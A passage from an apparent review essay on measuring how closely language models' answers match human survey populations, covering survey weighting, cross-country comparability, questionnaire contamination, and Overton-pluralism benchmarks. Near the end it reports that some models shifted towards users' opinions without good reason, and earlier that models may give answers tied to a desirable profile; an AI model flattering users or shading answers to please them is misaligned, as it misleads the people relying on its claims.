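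$$\text{unweighted: } 0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 40 = 60\%$$

$$\text{weighted: } 0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 40 = 52\%$$

The correction has a cost in precision. With weights wᵢ, the sample is about as informative as an unweighted one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{500 \times 0.6^2 + 500 \times 1.4^2} = 862$$

The noise floor should therefore be calculated for 862 people. In Kaminska's real example, from Austria, weighting lowered the estimated share of people who never use the internet from 19.5 to 16.6 per cent.

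Weights can't correct for differences between people who take part and people of the same age, gender, education and region who refuse. If half of the non-graduates in the invented country refuse, and only 20 per cent of the refusers support the policy, true support is 45 per cent, while the weighted estimate is 52. This matters for the European results because the models' answers agreed more with those of people who are interested in politics. Uninterested people are probably less willing to do a long interview about society, and if so, the models' overall scores are slightly too high.

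### Weights between countries

To build a reference for a continent or the world, researchers also have to decide how much each country counts. One of the two sets of weights supplied by the World Values Survey counts every country as 1,000 people, so each of Germany's 1,528 respondents gets a weight of 0.654, according to the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry *World Values Survey* (2023).

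The other approach weights countries by population. Each of 1,200 Egyptian respondents stands for 82,017 people in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), and each of 1,000 Uruguayan respondents stands for 3,485 in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). The totals, 98.4 million and 3.5 million, are roughly the countries' whole populations, including children, although only adults answered.

Suppose 20 per cent of Egyptians and 80 per cent of Uruguayans accept some practice. The share for the two countries combined depends almost entirely on how much weight each country gets.

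| What counts equally | Egypt's weight | Uruguay's weight | Combined share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each respondent | 55% | 45% | 47% |
| Each country | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each inhabitant | 97% | 3% | 22% |

A model that accepts the practice half the time matches the second reference exactly and differs from the third by 28 points. Counting inhabitants equally suits a claim about people in general, but Uruguay's answers then barely affect the reference. If countries count equally instead, Uruguay's answers carry as much weight as Egypt's, but each Uruguayan has 28 times the influence of an Egyptian.

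Kaminska recommends population weights as the default for the European Social Survey. Wightman and colleagues left them out to keep large countries from dominating, so each country counts roughly in proportion to its number of respondents. Cyprus therefore has about two-fifths of the influence of an average country. The choice doesn't affect each country's own score, but it can change the overall score and the gaps between social groups.

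Liu and colleagues treat the average human distribution as a plausible goal for a model, because no model can match every country at once. They call a model "over-aligned" with a country if it is closer to that country than the global average is. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 was over-aligned with some rich countries and under-aligned with most others, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. If the global average weighted China by its population, some of these results would probably change.

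### Missing countries and people

The World Values Survey's list for 2017–2022 includes only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. South Africa is missing, although researchers have since surveyed it for the next wave, with a sample about three times the usual size, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, published by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond.

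The dates in the wave's name are not exact either. European Values Study's *New dataset versions* notes that the final update, in April 2024, added Indian data from 2023. Anyone who built a "world" reference from an earlier file left out India, the most populous country, and weighting can't correct the omission because those files contain no Indian respondents.

Within the countries on the list, smaller linguistic minorities may also have had to answer in a second language or not at all, because national teams only had to translate the questionnaire into languages spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population. Most countries used face-to-face interviews, but Canada and the Netherlands used online forms, and people may be franker about religion or sex when no interviewer is present. The survey method could therefore explain part of any difference between a model's distance from the Dutch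 and its distance from Nigerians.

### Whether translated questions measure the same thing

Even an accurate translation can draw a different answer from people who hold the same value equally strongly. Survey researchers test for this with a model of each country's average answer:

$$\bar{x}_{ic} = \tau_{ic} + \lambda_{ic}\,\xi_c$$

Here x̄ is the average answer to question i in country c, and ξ is how strongly people there hold the underlying value, such as security. The loading λ is how much the average answer rises with ξ, and the intercept τ is the average answer when ξ is zero. If two countries have the same ξ and λ but their intercepts differ by 0.4, their average answers will differ by 0.4 even though people in both countries hold the value equally strongly.

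Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested three increasingly strict conditions on the European Social Survey's 21 values questions, using 39,596 respondents in 20 countries:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions measure the same value in every country.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal, which is necessary for the value to have the same meaning everywhere.
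- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal too, so that researchers can compare averages.

The first two conditions held after Davidov and colleagues merged Schwartz's ten values into seven, because some neighbouring values were too closely correlated to separate. The third failed when all 20 countries were compared together, but particular countries could still be compared with each other. For example, Denmark and Spain became comparable on all seven values once the model allowed different intercepts for five questions. In that comparison, Spaniards put more weight on security and Danes put more on pleasure.

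Wightman and colleagues cite this work as a sign that the concepts are stable enough across Europe. That is reasonable for what the values mean, but their agreement score compares raw answers, which also depend on the intercepts. Part of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria could therefore come from differences in how people respond to the questions, rather than in the values they hold.

The World Values Survey covers a wider range of countries, but its measures seem less comparable between them. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, conclude that its value scales are comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reply that such tests of comparability apply the wrong standard. They argue that a country-level measure is valid if it relates to other variables as theory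 predicts, even if individuals' answers to its questions don't correlate with each other.

In a later defence, *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) attribute failed tests largely to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's people accept homosexuality and 50 per cent accept divorce. Even if everyone in the first group is also in the second, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.23, whereas it could reach 1 if both had 50 per cent support. The low correlation would not mean that people had misunderstood either question.

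Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that statistical methods for ordered categories already deal with this problem. They also object that relating country scores to other measures assumes the scores are comparable, which is the point in dispute. This objection seems strong. An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by claiming only that a model's answers to particular questions resemble those of Danes, since claiming that the model shares Danish values would require the comparability test.

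### Questionnaires in the training data

A model's training data may include the questionnaire and even the published results. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the 40-item one from which the European Social Survey took its values questions. GPT-5 correctly filled in a missing keyword in 79 per cent of items. When told to answer so that it got a particular score, it missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 2 points for random answers.

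The models were very good at naming the trait each item measures, but that doesn't require having memorized the items, since anyone can guess that a sentence about thinking up new ideas concerns creativity. When the models had to reproduce items from the item numbers alone, their attempts were on average no closer to the originals than a general description of the trait was. GPT-5's attempts were clearly closer, so contamination seems to vary a lot between models.

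The effect on a test depends on what the test is meant to show. If the claim is only that a model can state Egypt's percentages correctly, it doesn't matter whether the model memorised them from a table of Egyptian answers. But someone replacing a survey with a model needs it to predict answers to new questions, and a score based on memorised answers is weak evidence that it can. Familiarity with a questionnaire can also lead a model to give the answers it associates with a desirable profile, and these may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

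Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because researchers have used the World Values Survey so heavily. That reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it, since the European survey's values questions date from 2002. Unpublished results are safer. According to Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, the next wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. European Values Study's *Survey 2026* gives December 2025 as the start of its new fieldwork. An evaluator could record a model's predictions before the results appear. A lower score than on older results would suggest contamination, although real changes in opinion could also lower the score.

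### Changes in opinion over time

Opinion has changed enough since the 1980s to make an undated reference misleading. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev tracked country averages on 40 questions across all seven waves of the World Values Survey, using answers from 406,185 people. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation of the country averages grew by 141 per cent for the acceptability of homosexuality and by 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children.

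| Share naming obedience as an important quality in children | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan | 32% | 49% |

A model that matched Australians in their first survey would now be 21 points off, and closer to Pakistan's original figure than to Australia's latest one. The divergence also appeared among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so new countries joining the survey can't fully explain it. On the seven questions that diverged most, the divergence grew most clearly over the first five waves and then levelled off. This is compatible with the stable order of countries on the cultural map, since countries can move apart without changing order. But the divergence does count against averaging a country's position over several survey years, as Tao and colleagues did, because the average may not describe any particular year.

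Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with survey answers from 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, using 75 questions common to all three waves. Both models were closest to the newest wave. The researchers suggest that recent human feedback and the growth of online text explain this. However, they included only countries that the models already matched about as well as the global average did. If they selected these countries using scores on the newest wave, the selection alone could have favoured that wave. The comparison also ends in 2022, so it can't show whether a model has kept up with opinion since then.

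### What a documented reference would state

Much of the necessary information already exists in survey records. The table fills in an example for a claim about Germany.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults living in private households in Germany for at least six months, of any nationality |
| Fieldwork | 2017–2018 |
| Data file | World Values Survey wave 7, version 5.0, published in 2022 |
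| Sample | 1,528 respondents |
| Interviews | Face to face, in German |
| Weights | The variables used to correct the sample, and the effective sample size |
| Questions | Exact wording, any questions dropped and why, and the treatment of "don't know" |
| Comparability | The result of an invariance test, if the claim is about values and compares countries |

A reference for several countries would also need the full list of countries and the weight of each. The evaluator should report the model's version, the test date, the language of the prompts and the training data cutoff. If the cutoff is later than 2022, the training data may include the German results.

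## Whether a model should mirror a population

Suppose 10 per cent of a population believes that the Earth is flat. A model that always answers "round" has a total variation distance of 0.10 from that population, while a model that answers "flat" one time in ten has a distance of 0. The second model resembles the population more closely, but hardly anyone would want to use it. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that a model with access to scientific evidence shouldn't copy a misinformed public.

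A distance measures how closely a model resembles a population, but the claim that it *ought* to resemble that population needs a separate argument, which researchers often don't give. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of 281 papers, found that many didn't define the target population well enough and that few gave theoretical reasons for their design choices. Santurkar and colleagues warned that a model representing human opinion perfectly might also replicate human biases, and that developers shouldn't blindly optimise OpinionQA scores.

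Distances are still useful to people who reject mirroring. An evaluator who finds that a model is closer to rich people than to poor people learns which way it leans, even if the model shouldn't copy either group.

### The case for mirroring

A model that always gives the same answer to a contested question of values takes a side. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that people disagree both about values and about how to choose between them, which leaves a gap in the justification for building any particular values into a model. Giving each answer as often as the population does is one way to fill this gap, because the developer's opinions don't affect the result and no group gets more influence than its numbers warrant.

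The usual way of training on human feedback doesn't have this property. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider a population that splits 51/49 between two answers. If a developer trains a model purely to maximise predicted approval, it gives the first answer every time. If two people in a hundred change their minds, it switches to the second answer every time. Kim and colleagues propose instead that a model's probability of giving answer k, πₖ, should satisfy

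$$\pi_k \ge \alpha\, w_k$$

where wₖ is the share of people whose first choice is k. At α = 1, the model matches the shares exactly.

Exact matching is equivalent to picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer, which social choice theorists call a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that, for a standard model of preferences, nobody can gain from lying under this rule. A person's report matters only if that person is picked, and then an honest report serves them best. Averaging is easier to manipulate, because someone who wants the average to be 4 can report 5 to pull it up.

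Developers may not have the data to apply the rule, because they usually collect choices between pairs of answers. Suppose half of the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though A is then nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares are compatible with the choices and keep the model close to those shares.

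### False beliefs, prejudice and lotteries

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that many widespread views don't deserve copying. They cite estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable. A model that mirrored these views could help perpetuate physical punishment and bribery.

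Kazeev and Phan want developers to train models for competence, subject to constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those constraints, they think a model should adapt to legitimate differences, such as how much weight people give to family obligations. They respond to the objection that public opinion has democratic legitimacy by arguing that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators a company paid. They concede that the constraints come from a particular tradition, but argue that each is based on something other than popularity, as accuracy is based on reality.

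Kazeev and Phan's test works well for the shape of the Earth but less well for prejudice. They say that views on gender roles have no external benchmark, so many such views would count as legitimate differences under their test. Yet they don't want a model to reproduce a population's misogyny. Excluding it requires a moral premise, such as the equal standing of women, that doesn't follow from accuracy or lawfulness.

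Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching a population will repeat common opinions more often, even harmful ones, and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. The target is then no longer the population's distribution, so a model that correctly leaves out an unreasonable answer will score worse on distance from that distribution.

Random answers are also a poor way to give advice, because a fixed answer suits more people. If 80 per cent of people oppose a policy, a model that always opposes it agrees with 80 per cent of users, while one that opposes it 80 per cent of the time agrees with only 68 per cent on average. A defender of mirroring can reply that random answers give the minority its preferred answer one time in five. That is a serious argument when one decision has to bind everyone, as in the kidney allocation and food distribution cases that Wojtowicz and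 colleagues study. But a chatbot can describe both positions to every user, so it does not have to choose between them at random.

Even for binding decisions, shares don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer one food distribution plan and 10 would go hungry under it. A random dictatorship would choose that plan nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group, but these rules require information about how strongly people care.

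### Showing the range of reasonable views

An alternative for contested questions is Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents all the reasonable views, so users don't depend on luck to hear a minority position. This risks false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such answers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 prompts on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts. They then showed the models' answers to 7,434 Americans, who stated their own position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the average approval of GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

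| Type of answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Conservative view only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal view only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People approved only slightly less of an answer when it included their opponents' case, though the drop was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower than for an answer that took only their side. One participant complained that school vouchers don't have two sides.

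Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, and where no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They criticise measures that count only how many views an answer includes, because adding a view can lower another group's approval and makes the answer longer.

### The Overton benchmark

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a measure of this kind in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 about subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant answered three questions in a sentence or two, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented their own view, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

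A clustering algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike on each question. It compared two people only on statements that both had voted on, and chose the number of groups that separated them best. Participants approved of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups, so the groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion.

A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. For a question with V viewpoints, the plain and weighted scores are

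$$C = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathbf{1}[\bar r_v \ge 4], \qquad C_w = \sum_{v=1}^{V} w_v\,\mathbf{1}[\bar r_v \ge 4]$$

where r̄ᵥ is the group's average rating and wᵥ is its share of participants. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which scored 0.33, but 66 per cent of participants held one of those two, so its weighted score was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

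Average scores over all 60 questions, adjusted for difficulty, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma differed reliably from the overall average. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score only to 0.69. On the weighted score, a hypothetical response that satisfied just the largest group on each question would get 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower than that.

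The ranking depended heavily on the subject. O4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that models with higher coverage tended to look more politically slanted in another study, but with only seven models, the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance.

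To avoid repeating the study for every new model, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions from each person's written answer and their ratings of other responses. Its typical error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings. Model scores based on these predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with scores based on the human ratings.

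The 0.88 overstates how well the automated version ranks models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced the human ratings for one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. Ranking all eight models by their published predicted scores gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Most of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. The automated version may help developers discard weak candidates, but it can't yet replace human ratings for choosing between similar models.

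Developers have started to use it anyway. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to models trained for wider coverage but changed the judge's instructions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

### Which views count

A model can cover a population's views without matching the share of people who hold each one, but measuring coverage still requires a reference population. The benchmark uses English-speaking Americans on a recruitment website, about 60 per question. It counts every group the algorithm finds as a viewpoint, including all 19 found on one question, without separately checking that the view is reasonable.

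The number of groups strongly affects the plain score. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered the views of 82 per cent of participants but scored only 0.15, because the algorithm had found 13 viewpoints and the response covered two. On whether Russia is an ally, it scored 0.50 because it covered half of the viewpoints, though only 7 per cent of participants held them. An evaluator who thinks the first response was better needs to weight each viewpoint by the share of the population that holds it.

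Excluding very rare views also requires knowing those shares. A threshold of, say, 5 per cent support would remove some eccentric positions but keep any prejudice that met it. It would also produce a different list of views in each country. Wu and Bodhwani found four attempts at Overton pluralism with a clear human reference, and all four set the range for an undivided population rather than separately for countries or subgroups.

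Other researchers find the views in existing text. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes one benchmark that extracts opinions from crowd discussions and another that uses book reviews. The reference population is then whoever takes part in the discussions or writes the reviews. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) recommends setting the boundary through public procedures that respect rights and that people can contest. People whose views were excluded could then see why and object, though the choice still wouldn't be neutral.

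### Matching the benchmark to the use

The case for each benchmark depends on what the model is for.

| Use | Main benchmark | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a survey | Full distribution, within each group that the results will describe | Hiding a minority or its size |
| General assistant | Accuracy on facts, coverage of reasonable views on values | Presenting one contested view as settled |
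| Personalised assistant | The person's own preferences | Stereotyping or flattering the user |
| Comparing cultures | National means and the size of the gaps between them | Inventing, reversing or shrinking a difference |

Simulating a survey is the clearest case for mirroring a population, including its prejudices. A ministry that wants to know how many parents hit their children can't find out from a model that gives the socially approved answer. Training a model to be a good assistant can make it worse at this kind of simulation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 models before and after such training on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds. The version without this training predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The trained version usually did better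 on one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people stay closer to textbook behaviour. A company may therefore need separate models for advising people and simulating them.

Defenders of the four benchmarks would still disagree about how much detail a simulation needs. A national total is enough to forecast a referendum, but not to plan a campaign aimed at young voters. Defenders of individual matching would add that correct group totals are not enough to predict how particular people would respond to a treatment.

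A general assistant has no obvious population to mirror. On factual questions it should follow the evidence, and on questions of value it can describe the main positions. Measuring its distance from different groups is still a useful check for hidden favouritism. Defenders of the full distribution would probably prefer the weighted coverage score, so that missing a majority view lowers the score more than missing a rare one. Defenders of subgroup targets would prefer to count small groups equally with large ones. National averages have the smaller role of filling in what a user leaves unsaid. Kazeev and Phan give the example of someone who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country, though they would rather the model asked which country.

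A personalised assistant should be judged on how well it serves the individual, since an answer that suits the average person of the same age and income may not suit the user. But predicting someone's opinion is different from agreeing with it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can present a wide range of views across a population and still give in to each user. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards agreement on contested questions without good reason. A sensible evaluation would therefore reward a model for learning a user's goals and tastes, and penalise it for changing factual claims to please them. The remaining dispute is about new users. Defenders of subgroup targets would start from group averages, while their opponents would ask the user, especially as demographic details have added so little to predictions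 of individuals.

Comparing cultures means comparing groups, so the mean is a reasonable starting point, and the model only has to report the differences correctly. An aid agency might use the same leaflet everywhere if it relied on a model that understated the differences, or stereotype everyone in a country if the model exaggerated them. Defenders of the full distribution would also want the model to report how much countries overlap, and defenders of subgroup targets would object to a single figure for a country as divided as India.

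### What studies of users could settle

Some of these disagreements are about how people react to answers, which researchers can test. Stray and colleagues have shown that Americans on opposite sides can approve of the same answer. But each participant rated single answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the study doesn't show which kind of assistant people would keep using or whether it would help them.

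A longer trial could randomly assign people to assistants that give one view, a range of views, or a range of views along with how much support each has. After some weeks, researchers could test whether users understood their opponents' arguments, could estimate how common each view was, and still stood by decisions they had made with the assistant's advice. Comparing opinions across users would also show whether a single widely used assistant makes people's views more alike. Another group could use an assistant that picks its answers at random in proportion to how common they are in the population, to test whether anyone benefits from that form of mirroring. It would also help to repeat the trial in several countries, since both the Overton benchmark and the approval study used only Americans.

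Approval ratings can't establish which views deserve a place in an answer. If most people in a country approved of an assistant that left out a religious minority's position, their ratings would show what the majority prefers, but the minority would still have a complaint. Collecting more ratings also can't establish how much one group's dissatisfaction should count against another's. Stray and colleagues aim for equal approval from both sides regardless of their size, but they note that someone could instead make approval proportional to the size of each side. Choosing between those rules raises the same question as choosing between the plain and weighted coverage scores.
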